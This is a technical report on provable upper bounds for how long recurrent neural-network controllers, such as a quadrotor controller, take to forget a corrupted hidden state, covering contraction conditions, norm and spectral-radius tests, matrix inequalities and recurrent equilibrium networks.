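# Weight-based upper bounds on how long a recurrent neural-network controller takes to forget its starting state, and their use in safety assurance

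## What it means for a recurrent controller to forget its starting state

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of internal numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Control engineers use these networks because the hidden state lets past measurements, as well as current ones, shape each control action. But if the hidden state starts out wrong, or a burst of bad sensor readings corrupts it, the network's output may stay distorted for some time, even while new readings are correct.

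For certain recurrent networks, the time taken to forget the starting state has a provable upper limit. Engineers can compute this limit from the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the range of its possible inputs, without running a test. In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) derived such a limit for one widely used type of recurrent network and proposed it as a formal requirement for assessing the quality of these networks.

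### A burst of false readings

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a recurrent controller for quadrotors, which are small aircraft with four rotors. It is a convenient example because it has only 2,084 parameters and a hidden state of 16 numbers. At each step, the controller takes in the aircraft's position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, along with its own previous command, and computes four motor commands. Each step in training represented 10 milliseconds of flight. The commands move the aircraft, which changes the next readings. Control engineers call the aircraft the plant, meaning the physical system under control, and the plant and controller together form a closed loop.

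Now suppose the velocity readings are false for ten steps (a tenth of a second) and correct from then on. During those ten steps, the controller computes each new hidden state from the old one and a false reading. At the eleventh step the reading is correct, but the hidden state is not what it would have been without the false readings, and the motor commands depend on both the reading and the hidden state.

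Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula from the 16 numbers in this controller's hidden state to the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio, and it accounted for about 95% of the variation. They suspect that the controller estimates such quantities mainly from changes in velocity. When they delayed the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, they reproduced the vertical oscillations that some of their real quadrotors had shown. The delay was a lasting fault rather than a burst, but the result suggests that a short period of false velocity readings could leave the controller issuing commands that suit a heavier or lighter aircraft.

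A fault of this general kind destroyed a spacecraft in 2016, though the software involved contained no neural network. Schiaparelli, a Mars lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), rotated faster than expected after its parachute opened, and the unit that measures rotation stayed at the top of its range for about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*. The lander then steadied itself, but Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the guidance computer kept the wrong orientation. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), this error combined with later radar measurements to produce an altitude below ground level, so the lander released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and fell from about 3.7 kilometres. Software that calculates orientation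 by adding up rotation rates cannot correct an old error by itself, because even correct new readings are added to the wrong total.

### Convergence time, recovery time and tolerance

Write x(t) for the input at step t, h(t) for the hidden state and y(t) for the output. Run two copies of the same controller on the same inputs, but start them from different hidden states. The convergence time is the number of steps until their outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, written e, and stay that close for good. (The letter e stands for this number throughout, not for the base of natural logarithms.)

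The definition needs a tolerance because in most networks of this kind the difference keeps shrinking but never reaches exactly zero, so requiring perfect agreement would make the convergence time infinite. Yoshihara and colleagues argue that a difference below some threshold is enough in practice, since numerical and rounding errors are present anyway. Engineers choose the threshold to suit the plant. If motor commands run from −1 to 1, a tolerance of 0.01 is half a percent of the full range, which may be negligible for one aircraft and too coarse for another.

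Recovery time applies the same idea to a disturbance. Yoshihara and colleagues compare two runs that begin in the same hidden state, one with normal inputs and one with disturbed inputs, and assume that the two input sequences agree from some step t₀ onwards. The recovery time is the number of steps after t₀ until the outputs agree to within e and remain so. From t₀ onwards the runs differ only in their hidden states, so recovery is an ordinary case of convergence. An upper bound on convergence time that holds for every pair of hidden states the network can reach therefore also bounds the recovery time for any disturbance that could have produced such a pair.

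The definition depends heavily on the assumption that the inputs agree after t₀. This may not hold in flight, where wrong commands alter what the sensors measure next. Sensor faults can also recur. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three air data units on a 2008 Qantas flight intermittently put out wrong values, and the flight computers pitched the aircraft down in response. Under the definition above, the time to forget must be measured again from each new spike.

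In this report, convergence time is how long a finished controller takes to forget its starting state. Only the hidden state changes during this time, which lasts milliseconds or seconds, because the weights are already fixed. "Convergence" is also a common term for the point in training when further adjustment of the weights stops improving the network. A network whose training has converged may still never forget its starting state. The quadrotor controller's training converged after about 1,000 passes of its final phase, which took 1.9 hours on a laptop.

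### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example has a single number as its hidden state, which is also its output:

h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t) + x(t))

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. The bound follows from two properties of tanh. Its values always lie between −1 and 1, so two hidden states can never differ by more than 2. Its slope never exceeds 1, so applying it never increases the distance between two numbers: |tanh(a) − tanh(b)| ≤ |a − b|.

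Let d(t) be the distance between the hidden states of two runs with the same inputs. In the next step both runs multiply their state by w and add the same x(t), which cancels when one subtracts one run from the other. Then tanh either preserves the distance or reduces it. So

d(t+1) ≤ w d(t), and after T steps d(T) ≤ 2wᵀ.

The runs have certainly converged once 2wᵀ ≤ e. Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

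T = ln(2/e) / ln(1/w), rounded up to a whole number of steps.

For e = 0.01, the numerator is ln(200), about 5.30. At w = 0.9 the denominator is about 0.105, so the bound is 51 steps, or 0.51 seconds with a control period of 10 milliseconds. At w = 0.99 the denominator is about 0.01005, so the bound is 528 steps, or 5.28 seconds, which is longer than the 5-second sequences used to train the quadrotor controller.

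| Weight w | Bound for e = 0.01 (steps) | Bound at 10 ms per step | True worst case (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.08 s | 8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.51 s | 44 |
| 0.99 | 528 | 5.28 s | about 350 |
| 0.999 | 5,296 | 52.96 s | about 2,400 |

The bound depends far more on the weight than on the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the bound at w = 0.9 only from 51 to 73 steps, while raising w from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten.

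The last column of the table can be computed only because the example is so simple. Two numbers a fixed distance apart stay furthest apart under tanh when they sit symmetrically on either side of zero. Forgetting is therefore slowest when the input is zero and the starting states are at the two extremes, so one can simulate that case and count the steps. At w = 0.9 the count is 44. The formula gives 51 because it treats tanh as a straight line of slope 1, which is accurate near zero but too steep elsewhere.

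A test would typically show a much shorter time. With the same weight and the same extreme starting states, but a constant input of 1, the two runs agree to within 0.01 after 4 steps, because that input pushes both states into the flat part of the curve. This test shows that the worst case is at least 4 steps, whereas the proof shows that it is at most 51. More tests can only raise that lower bound towards 44, and for a larger network nobody would know when the tests had reached the worst case.

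At w = 1 the formula gives no finite bound, because it divides by ln(1/w), which is zero. The network still forgets, but extremely slowly. With zero input and extreme starting states, the difference between two runs takes about 60,000 steps to fall to 0.01, or ten minutes at 10 milliseconds a step. When w is above 1, the network may never forget its starting state. With w = 1.5 and zero input, runs that start above zero settle near 0.86 and runs that start below zero settle near −0.86.

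### Norms, spectral radius, contraction and δISS

Practical controllers have many units, so the difference between two hidden states is a list of numbers, a vector, and a matrix of weights takes the place of w. To say that a vector shrinks, one needs a measure of its size, called a norm. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and the maximum norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs:

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²) and ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|.

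The corresponding norm of a matrix A is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector in one multiplication:

‖A‖ = max ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖, over all v other than zero.

The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ, the factors by which A scales those special vectors whose direction it leaves alone:

ρ(A) = max |λᵢ|.

The spectral radius governs how a vector's length changes over many multiplications, while the norm limits how much it can grow in one. The two can differ widely. In *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, Revay and Manchester (2019) give the matrix with rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8), which has a spectral radius of 0.8 but a norm of 1.44. Repeated multiplication by this matrix can double a vector's length before shrinking it towards zero. This is one reason conditions for networks with many units are more complicated than the single-unit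 condition "w below 1".

Contraction is the general form of the shrinking in the one-unit example. A network is contracting if, for any two starting states and any shared input sequence,

‖h₁(t) − h₂(t)‖ ≤ K αᵗ ‖h₁(0) − h₂(0)‖, with α below 1.

This means that the distance between the two runs shrinks at least geometrically, up to a constant factor. *R2DN* (2025) calls α the contraction rate and K the overshoot. A smaller α means faster forgetting, and K allows for temporary growth like that just described. If D is the largest possible distance between two starting states, the convergence bound becomes T = ln(KD/e) / ln(1/α), again rounded up. The one-unit network is the case K = 1, D = 2, α = w.

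A similar result holds in continuous time. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* that, under a condition on the network's equations, the distance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−κt), where κ is a gain that the designer sets. They also trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common recurrent design, without this condition and found that they became contracting on a mobile-robot task. They take this as a hint that good training tends to produce contraction. They tested this on only one task, and a designer who relies on the tendency still has to check the trained network.

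Some definitions of forgetting are weaker. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) calls a network "uniformly state contracting" if a single sequence that tends to zero, however slowly, bounds the distance for all inputs. The one-unit network with w = 1 meets this definition despite its ten-minute wait. Setting a time limit also requires knowing how fast the sequence tends to zero.

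Contraction compares runs with identical inputs, and, as *BoBDeLaN* (2026) points out, it does not by itself measure how much the state changes when the inputs differ. Incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS, covers both:

‖h₁(t) − h₂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖h₁(0) − h₂(0)‖, t) + γ(largest input difference up to time t).

The function β grows with the distance between the two initial states and decays to zero over time, while γ is zero when the inputs agree and grows with the difference between them. As D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2023) explain in *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks*, this means that in the long run the states depend only on the inputs, not on the starting state.

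For the one-unit network, both functions have explicit formulas. The initial distance contributes wᵗ d(0), which is the β term, and inputs that differ by at most M contribute at most M/(1 − w). At w = 0.9, a constant sensor offset of 0.02 can shift the state by up to 0.2, and this shift can persist as long as the offset does. When a burst ends at t₀, the input difference becomes zero, so restarting the inequality there leaves only β, which gives the bound on recovery time.

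### What a data-independent bound still depends on

Yoshihara and colleagues call their bound data-independent, meaning that no test recordings enter the calculation. Their statement that it "depends solely on the model's weight parameters" is a little too strong, because the formulas also contain the largest permitted input and the tolerance e. They divide e by the norm of the output weights because those weights can magnify a difference in the hidden state. The bound needs computing again if retraining changes the weights, the input range widens or the tolerance tightens.

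The one-unit example does not show how the input range matters, because tanh caps the hidden state whatever the input. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) has a formula, which assumes no built-in cap, for how many recent inputs are enough to reproduce a contracting network's state to within a given error, starting from a state of zero. Like the result above, this number is logarithmic, but the largest input size appears inside the logarithm. With the example's numbers (w = 0.9, error 0.01), the formula gives 66 steps for inputs of size up to 1 and 73 for inputs of size up to 2.

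Despite these dependencies, the bound covers every input sequence within the permitted range. Yoshihara and colleagues say that tests on data give only sparse guarantees for nonlinear networks, while theory is limited in scope but exhaustive within it, and they recommend using both. The limited scope matters most for sensor faults. Their theorem assumes that disturbed inputs, as well as normal ones, stay within the permitted range, but a broken sensor may well report a value far outside it. Software can satisfy the assumption by clipping each reading to the range before it reaches the network.

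## Proofs for simple recurrent networks: norms, spectral radius and contraction

Mathematicians have studied how long recurrent networks take to settle since at least the early 1980s. Ho and De Wilde (1995), in *General transient length upper bound for recurrent neural networks*, computed an upper limit on a network's transient length, the number of steps before it reaches an equilibrium. They used a Lyapunov function, which is a number computed from the network's state that keeps falling until the network stops changing. If this number can fall only so far in total, and each change of state lowers it by at least a fixed amount, then the network can change state only a limited number of times.

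A network of ten two-valued units shows how the counting works. Each unit i holds a value sᵢ of +1 or −1, and each pair of units shares a weight of +1 or −1. The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of the weighted sum of the other nine. The Lyapunov function is the Hopfield energy, which Ho and De Wilde's method also yields:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over the 45 pairs of units.

The energy lies between −45 and 45, so it can fall by at most 90. Each flip lowers it by twice the absolute value of a sum of nine ±1 terms. That sum is odd, so its absolute value is at least 1 and each flip lowers the energy by at least 2. The network therefore comes to rest after at most 45 flips.

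A network can settle without forgetting its starting state, however. Reversing all ten signs leaves the energy unchanged, so every resting state in this network has a mirror image that is also a resting state. Two runs can therefore both settle within 45 flips and differ in all ten units permanently. A controller also receives new readings at every step, and each reading changes the energy function, so the energy may rise again before the network has settled. For a controller, the distance between two runs is more useful to track, since it can shrink while both runs keep changing.

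### The norm test

Consider a network of n units,

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t)),

where W and U are weight matrices and tanh acts on each unit separately. Let d(t) be the difference between the hidden states of two runs with the same inputs. As in the one-unit example, the input term cancels and tanh cannot increase the difference in any unit. So

‖d(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖W d(t)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖d(t)‖.

If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network is contracting, with a rate of ‖W‖ and no overshoot. The states of two runs can differ by at most 2 in each unit, so the initial distance between them is at most 2√n for n units. For 16 units, this is 8. At ‖W‖ = 0.9, the two states then agree to within 0.01 after at most 64 steps, compared with 51 for the single unit in the previous section.

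Some networks use leaky units, which keep a share 1 − a of their old value at each step and take the remaining share a from the tanh. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) gives the corresponding factor as (1 − a) + a‖W‖. Leaky units pass the test under the same condition, ‖W‖ below 1, but they forget more slowly. With ‖W‖ = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and the time limit becomes about 13 times as long.

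Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, trace the norm test to Jaeger's *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (2001). An echo state network has fixed random internal weights, and training adjusts only the weights that read out its state. This works only if the network has the echo state property, meaning that the entire past input uniquely determines the present state. Passing the norm test is sufficient for this property. Miller and Hardt rediscovered the test in 2018, in the paper on stable recurrent models mentioned earlier.

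The echo state property is weaker than contraction. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, 2012) states that it is equivalent to uniform state contraction, the weaker kind of forgetting described in the previous section. Jaeger's original report gave a flawed version of this definition, which he corrected in 2010 after Tobias Strauss pointed out the error.

### Why the spectral radius is not enough

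A linear network, h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t), forgets its starting state exactly when the spectral radius ρ(W) is below 1. Many users of echo state networks apply the same rule to tanh networks and scale W until ρ(W) is below 1. Yildiz and colleagues call this a widespread misconception and think most users may share it.

A network of two units is enough to break the rule:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t) − 2h₂(t) + 2)

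h₂(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t) − 2h₂(t) + 10)

Both rows of W are (2, −2). Multiplying W by itself gives zero, so both eigenvalues are 0 and the linear version forgets everything in two steps. In the tanh version, 2h₁ − 2h₂ is never below −4. The argument of tanh in the second equation is therefore never below 6, and after one step h₂ stays within 0.00002 of 1. With h₂ at 1, the terms −2h₂ and +2 cancel in the first equation and leave, almost exactly,

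h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t)).

The one-unit network with a weight of 2 has two stable states, near 0.96 and −0.96, so runs that start at h₁ = 0.5 and h₁ = −0.5 never meet.

The linear network forgets because its two units cancel each other's influence. When the second unit reaches the flat part of its tanh, changes no longer pass through it and the cancellation stops, but the first unit still feeds back on itself with a weight of 2. More generally, for small differences between runs, tanh multiplies each row of W by a slope between 0 and 1. The spectral radius of W describes only the case where every slope is 1.

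A network with a spectral radius below 1 can fail to forget its starting state even without large constant inputs. Yildiz and colleagues give a weight matrix with rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1), whose spectral radius is 0.977. With zero input, the network has a stable state at the origin and two more near (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438). Small disturbances around the origin die out because tanh is almost linear there. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* therefore treats a spectral radius below 1 as proof of local contraction only. A larger disturbance can push the state towards one of the other two stable states, and it will not return to the origin. Testing this network only with small disturbances would not reveal the problem.

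If the spectral radius ρ(W) is above 1, the zero state is unstable under zero input, so *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) lists a spectral radius below 1 as a necessary condition for the echo state property. No data-independent bound on forgetting time can exist for a network of this form if ρ(W) is above 1 and its permitted inputs include zero.

A network with two stable states under zero input can still forget its starting state if its inputs stay far enough from zero. In the one-unit network with w = 1.5, for example, if x(t) is never below 3, the argument of tanh is never below 1.5. The slope there is at most 0.18, so the distance between two runs shrinks to at most 0.27 of its previous value at each step. Yildiz and colleagues note that a spectral radius well above 1 works best in many applications, depending on the input. For a safety argument, the permitted input range would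 have to exclude inputs that allow two stable states, and the software would have to enforce that range.

### Taking absolute values

The spectral radius of W misleads because it counts on cancellation between units. One can rule this out by bounding each unit separately. For unit i,

|dᵢ(t+1)| ≤ Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| |dⱼ(t)|.

Write |W| for the matrix W with all minus signs removed. This is the comparison matrix of the network. The inequalities for all the units together become |d(t+1)| ≤ |W| |d(t)|, entry by entry. Since |W| has no negative entries, one can apply the inequality again and again, and after k steps

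|d(k)| ≤ |W|ᵏ |d(0)|.

The right-hand side tends to zero for every d(0) exactly when ρ(|W|) is below 1. In the two-unit counterexample, every entry of |W| is 2, so its spectral radius is 4 and the network correctly fails the test.

Networks that fail the norm test can pass this one. The matrix with rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8), the earlier example of temporary growth, has a norm of 1.44. It has no negative entries, so ρ(|W|) equals ρ(W), which is 0.8. Computing the powers of |W| shows that any two runs of the corresponding tanh network agree to within 0.01 after 42 steps.

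A matrix can also pass the norm test but fail the spectral-radius test. D'Amico and colleagues give the matrix with rows (0.4178, −0.8544) and (0.8199, 0.3573), which acts much like a rotation combined with a slight shrinking. It passes the norm test with a norm of 0.957, but fails the other because removing the minus sign raises the spectral radius to 1.225. An engineer with a trained network should try both tests, since each can pass a network that the other fails.

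### Weighted distances and the general time formula

The norm test treats a difference of 0.1 in one unit as equal to a difference of 0.1 in any other. But a network may amplify a difference in one unit and damp the same difference in another. Give each unit a positive weight pᵢ, put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix P, and measure distance by

‖v‖_P = √(p₁v₁² + … + pₙvₙ²) = √(vᵀ P v).

(Here and below, the raised T marks the transpose of a vector or matrix.) The condition for contraction becomes

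Wᵀ P W ≼ γ² P, with γ below 1,

where the sign ≼ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. The proof takes two steps. Since tanh cannot increase the difference in any unit, and every pᵢ is positive, ‖d(t+1)‖_P is at most ‖W d(t)‖_P. The condition then says that ‖W d(t)‖_P is at most γ ‖d(t)‖_P. So the weighted distance shrinks by at least the factor γ in each step.

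A time limit requires ordinary distances at both ends, because engineers know the largest initial distance D in ordinary units and set the tolerance e on the output. Let κ be the condition number of P, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. For a diagonal P this is just the largest weight divided by the smallest. Converting to the weighted distance and back costs at most a factor of √κ, so after k steps

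‖d(k)‖ ≤ √κ γᵏ D.

If the output is y = C h, possibly with a term in the current input that cancels between the runs, the outputs differ by at most ‖C‖ times this amount. Setting the result equal to e and solving for the number of steps gives

T = ln(‖C‖ √κ D / e) / ln(1/γ), rounded up.

The bound depends only logarithmically on everything except γ, so even a very uneven P adds a tolerable number of steps. At γ = 0.9, √κ = 100 adds ln(100)/ln(1/0.9), or about 44 steps, compared with equal weights at the same γ.

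The choice of P affects γ as well as κ. Revay and Manchester show that the matrix with rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8) contracts when P has 1 and 10 on its diagonal. This choice gives a long time limit, and a more uneven P gives a much shorter one. In the table, the first diagonal entry of P is fixed at 1 and the second varies. The values are for a tanh network whose output is its state (‖C‖ = 1), with D = 2√2 and e = 0.01.

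| Second weight | √κ | γ | Time limit T (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.974 | 254 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.852 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.816 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.805 | 48 |

The smallest γ in the table does not give the shortest limit, because the last increase in κ lengthens the limit by more than the decrease in γ shortens it. An engineer should therefore choose P to minimise T itself.

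### Diagonal and general P

A general P also has entries off the diagonal, so its distance depends on products such as v₁v₂ too. This extra freedom is powerful for linear networks. *A networked small-gain theorem based on discrete-time diagonal stability* (2024) restates the result that a matrix has a spectral radius below 1 exactly when some such P satisfies WᵀPW ≺ P (the strict version of the condition above). The two-unit counterexample has a spectral radius below 1, so a suitable P exists for it, even though the network does not forget its starting state. Satisfying the inequality with a general P therefore does not prove that a tanh network forgets its starting state.

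The argument fails at the tanh step. Let P have rows (1, −0.95) and (−0.95, 1), and suppose the inputs to tanh in two runs differ by (1, 1). The squared weighted distance is 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1. If the second unit is on the flat part of its tanh and the first is not, the difference becomes roughly (1, 0), and its squared weighted distance is 1. Shrinking one unit's difference has made the weighted distance about three times as large. This cannot happen with a diagonal P, because the squared distance then has no negative cross terms to cancel the others.

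Diagonal weights are also easy to find. If ρ(|W|) is below 1 and every unit influences every other, directly or through further units, the formula pᵢ = uᵢ/vᵢ gives them, where u and v are positive vectors satisfying uᵀ|W| = ρ(|W|)uᵀ and |W|v = ρ(|W|)v. The resulting P gives γ = ρ(|W|). In other cases, a computer can search for the n weights.

When W and γ are fixed, the condition WᵀPW ≼ γ²P is linear in P, so finding P means solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI). An LMI requires a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. Its solutions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so standard solvers can find one or show that none exists. Repeating the search with different values of γ finds the smallest one that works. A general P has n(n+1)/2 unknown entries, compared with n for a diagonal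 P, and for tanh networks it needs a different inequality that treats W and tanh together.

### How much each condition covers

According to Kozachkov and colleagues, Buehner and Young arrived at the diagonal condition in 2006 by extending the norm test to diagonal P. Yildiz and colleagues restated the result in 2012, saying that a network has the echo state property for all inputs if W is diagonally Schur stable, meaning that WᵀPW ≺ P for some diagonal P. D'Amico and colleagues prove that their own condition is equivalent to the diagonal condition for plain tanh networks.

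The newer work by D'Amico and colleagues covers a more general class of networks, of the form h(t+1) = f(A h(t) + B x(t)), in which some units may be linear and others nonlinear with different maximum slopes. P must be diagonal for the nonlinear units, but it may have off-diagonal entries between linear ones. Many controllers have linear units because they store recent measurements and pass them from step to step. In one example with two steps of stored inputs and outputs, an earlier condition required a product of two norms to be below 0.707. The product was 0.880, but the network met the newer condition with a suitable P. LSTMs need a separate proof because they do not have this form. Their gates multiply the memory by factors that vary with the input and the state.

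D'Amico and colleagues also prove that their condition covers every network that passes the absolute-value test. An earlier version of their paper, *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks* (2022), makes the same comparison with the norm test and gives an example of an echo state network with a norm of 1.1413 that satisfies their condition with a diagonal P.

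D'Amico and colleagues compare their condition with the one for the contracting implicit networks of Revay and Manchester. These networks have an additional matrix E that multiplies the new state, which D'Amico and colleagues set to the identity before comparing. Their condition covers more networks under that restriction. But if E is free and set equal to P, the implicit condition for a single layer becomes the diagonal condition again, so the difference comes from the restriction.

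The diagonal condition would fail for some networks if its threshold were raised above 1. *State-space systems as dynamic generative models* (2024) describes two-unit networks that lack the echo state property even though their weighted norm, minimized over diagonal P, can be arbitrarily close to 1. Better conditions therefore have to use more information about tanh.

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, use the fact that tanh never decreases. The proofs above need only |tanh(a) − tanh(b)| ≤ |a − b|, which would also hold for a function that reversed the sign of every difference. Gokhale and colleagues show that with this weaker assumption their inequality reduces to the diagonal condition. When they include monotonicity, a general P becomes usable. Their condition is that, for some general P and some diagonal Q with positive entries, the matrix made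 of the blocks

−γ²P, WᵀQ (upper row)

QW, P − 2Q (lower row)

has no positive eigenvalues.

To see why this is enough, let g(t) = W d(t) be the difference between the arguments of tanh in the two runs. Multiplying the block matrix on both sides by the combined vector of d(t) and d(t+1) gives

‖d(t+1)‖_P² − γ²‖d(t)‖_P² + 2 Σ qᵢ dᵢ(t+1) (gᵢ(t) − dᵢ(t+1)) ≤ 0.

Because tanh is increasing with slope at most 1, dᵢ(t+1) lies between 0 and gᵢ(t). Every term in the sum is therefore nonnegative, and the inequality can hold only if ‖d(t+1)‖_P is at most γ‖d(t)‖_P. The time formula then applies unchanged.

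The two-unit counterexample shows how much the new inequality can improve on the older tests. If the rows (2, −2) are replaced by (c, −c), the eigenvalues remain 0 for every positive c. The norm, the spectral radius of |W| and the best diagonally weighted norm are all 2c, so the older tests prove contraction only for c below 0.5, while the new inequality proves it for every c below 1. For c = 0.8, taking Q as the identity and P with rows (1, −0.95) and (−0.95, 1) gives γ = 0.82 and √κ = 6.2, and the two states agree to within 0.01 after at most 38 steps. When c is above 1, suitable constant inputs again produce two stable states, so no condition can prove contraction there without restricting the inputs.

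| Condition | Rows (0.8, 1), (0, 0.8) | Rows (0.4178, −0.8544), (0.8199, 0.3573) | Rows (c, −c), (c, −c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of W below 1 | Fails (1.44) | Passes (0.957) | c below 0.5 |
| Spectral radius of \|W\| below 1 | Passes (0.8) | Fails (1.225) | c below 0.5 |
| Diagonal P | Passes | Passes | c below 0.5 |
| General P, using monotonicity | Passes | Passes | c below 1 |
| Spectral radius of W below 1 (proves nothing alone) | 0.8 | 0.92 | Any c |

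Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp, but they show tightness only for symmetric W, where the inequality recovers the best known rates for continuous-time networks. In discrete time, the simple norm test is already hard to improve on for symmetric W, because the norm equals the spectral radius. The new inequality is most useful for asymmetric matrices like the one in the example.

Engineers should also check whether a condition applies to continuous or discrete time, because control software runs in discrete steps and needs the discrete-time condition. Gokhale and colleagues prove that every weight matrix satisfying one of their discrete-time conditions also satisfies the matching continuous-time one, but the converse is false, as a single unit with weight −2 shows. In continuous time, the unit follows dh/dt = −h + tanh(−2h + x) and contracts for every input. In discrete time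 with no input, it follows h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) and ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96, so two runs that start on opposite sides of zero never converge.

The mistake about the spectral radius has a counterpart in continuous time. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that several machine-learning papers infer stability from the eigenvalues of the linearised network at each moment, and that this inference is not valid in general.

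A test can use the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the whole one-step map, instead of the weights. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* gives such a condition with a single P. The condition has to hold only within an invariant set, a region that the network cannot leave. If the permitted inputs keep some units on the flat part of their tanh, the slopes in this region are small, and the condition may hold even when all the tests in the table fail. The one-unit network with w = 1.5 and inputs of at least 3 is a simple example. For larger networks, someone first has to prove that the region is invariant.

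### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The tests so far apply to a finished network, which may fail them after a long and expensive training run. Enforcing them during training is harder, because WᵀPW then multiplies unknown weights by an unknown P and the set of solutions is no longer convex. Kozachkov and colleagues found no way to train weights while maintaining their absolute-value condition, so they generated the internal weights of small networks at random, checked them against the condition, and trained only the connections between the networks.

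Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid the problem by changing how the weights are computed. Training adjusts a list of unrestricted numbers, and a formula turns any such list into a contracting network. Leaving out constant offsets, the network is

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B₁ s(t) + B₂ x(t)

s(t) = tanh(C₁ h(t) + D₁₁ s(t) + D₁₂ x(t))

y(t) = C₂ h(t) + D₂₁ s(t) + D₂₂ x(t).

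The vector s(t) appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to solve for it at every step, which is why it is called an "equilibrium network". If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, the network can simply compute the entries of s(t) in order.

*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives the matrix inequality behind the guarantee. With a chosen rate γ added to it, the inequality requires the matrix made of the following blocks to have only positive eigenvalues:

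E + Eᵀ − P, −F, −G (upper row)

−Fᵀ, γ²P, −Jᵀ (middle row)

−Gᵀ, −J, 2Λ − N − Nᵀ (lower row)

Here Λ is diagonal with positive entries, and the network's weights are A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹G, C₁ = Λ⁻¹J and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹N. The proof is similar to the one for the 2026 condition. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the differences in h(t+1), h(t) and s(t), and using the monotonicity of tanh, gives ‖d(t+1)‖_P ≤ γ‖d(t)‖_P. The matrix inequality also guarantees that the equation for s(t) has exactly one solution.

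A simple construction makes the blocks satisfy the inequality. Multiplying any square matrix X of the right size by its own transpose and adding a small positive multiple of the identity always gives a matrix with only positive eigenvalues. This matrix is divided into nine blocks, which determine the network. The middle block divided by γ² is P, the blocks off the diagonal give F, G and J, and the corner blocks give E, Λ and N. Training can change X freely, and the resulting network will still be contracting.

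According to Revay and colleagues, the class contains all stable linear systems and all contracting recurrent and echo state networks known at the time. It also contains the tanh networks that strictly satisfy Gokhale and colleagues' discrete-time condition. If A and D₁₁ are zero and B₁ is the identity, the equations describe a plain tanh network with weight matrix C₁, and the inequality above becomes that condition. For this case, the 2026 paper gives an explicit test for an already trained network.

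The designer can therefore set the contraction rate before training by choosing γ. The 2021 tutorial uses P in the middle block instead of the γ²P above, so its condition guarantees contraction but leaves the rate to training. Prescribing the rate also limits how long the network can remember useful information.

The constraint for Revay and Manchester's implicit networks also includes a rate, λ, but it applies to the squared distance, so γ is √λ. Using λ itself in the time formula would give a limit half as long as it should be. The printed constraint also links the first and last weighting matrices the wrong way round, as P₀ = λP_L. It should be P_L = λP₀. With λ = 0.5, the single unit h(t+1) = max(0, 1.4h(t)) satisfies the printed constraint, even though its runs move apart whenever they start from different positive values.

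A correct γ does not fix T, because T also depends on κ and on how strongly the state affects the output. Training determines both, since κ is computed from P. Because s(t) contributes to the output, the time formula needs a bound on the combined effect through C₂ and D₂₁ in place of ‖C‖. Engineers can compute these numbers only after training, unless they restrict them in advance. The same applies if they later shrink the network with the method in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025), because the smaller network has its own P and output matrices.

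The largest initial distance D also needs a new calculation. In a plain tanh network every unit lies between −1 and 1, but the linear part of a recurrent equilibrium network has no such cap. For recovery from a disturbance, a limit like the one-unit network's M/(1 − w) still applies. If two runs start in the same state and their inputs never differ by more than M, the weighted distance between them never exceeds bM/(1 − γ), where b is the largest weighted distance that one step can add per unit of input difference. This limit is 10bM at γ = 0.9 and 100bM at γ = 0.99. A γ close to 1 therefore lengthens the recovery limit in two ways, because the runs can drift further apart during the disturbance and then take longer to come back together.

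## Proofs for gated networks: the LSTM recovery-time bound

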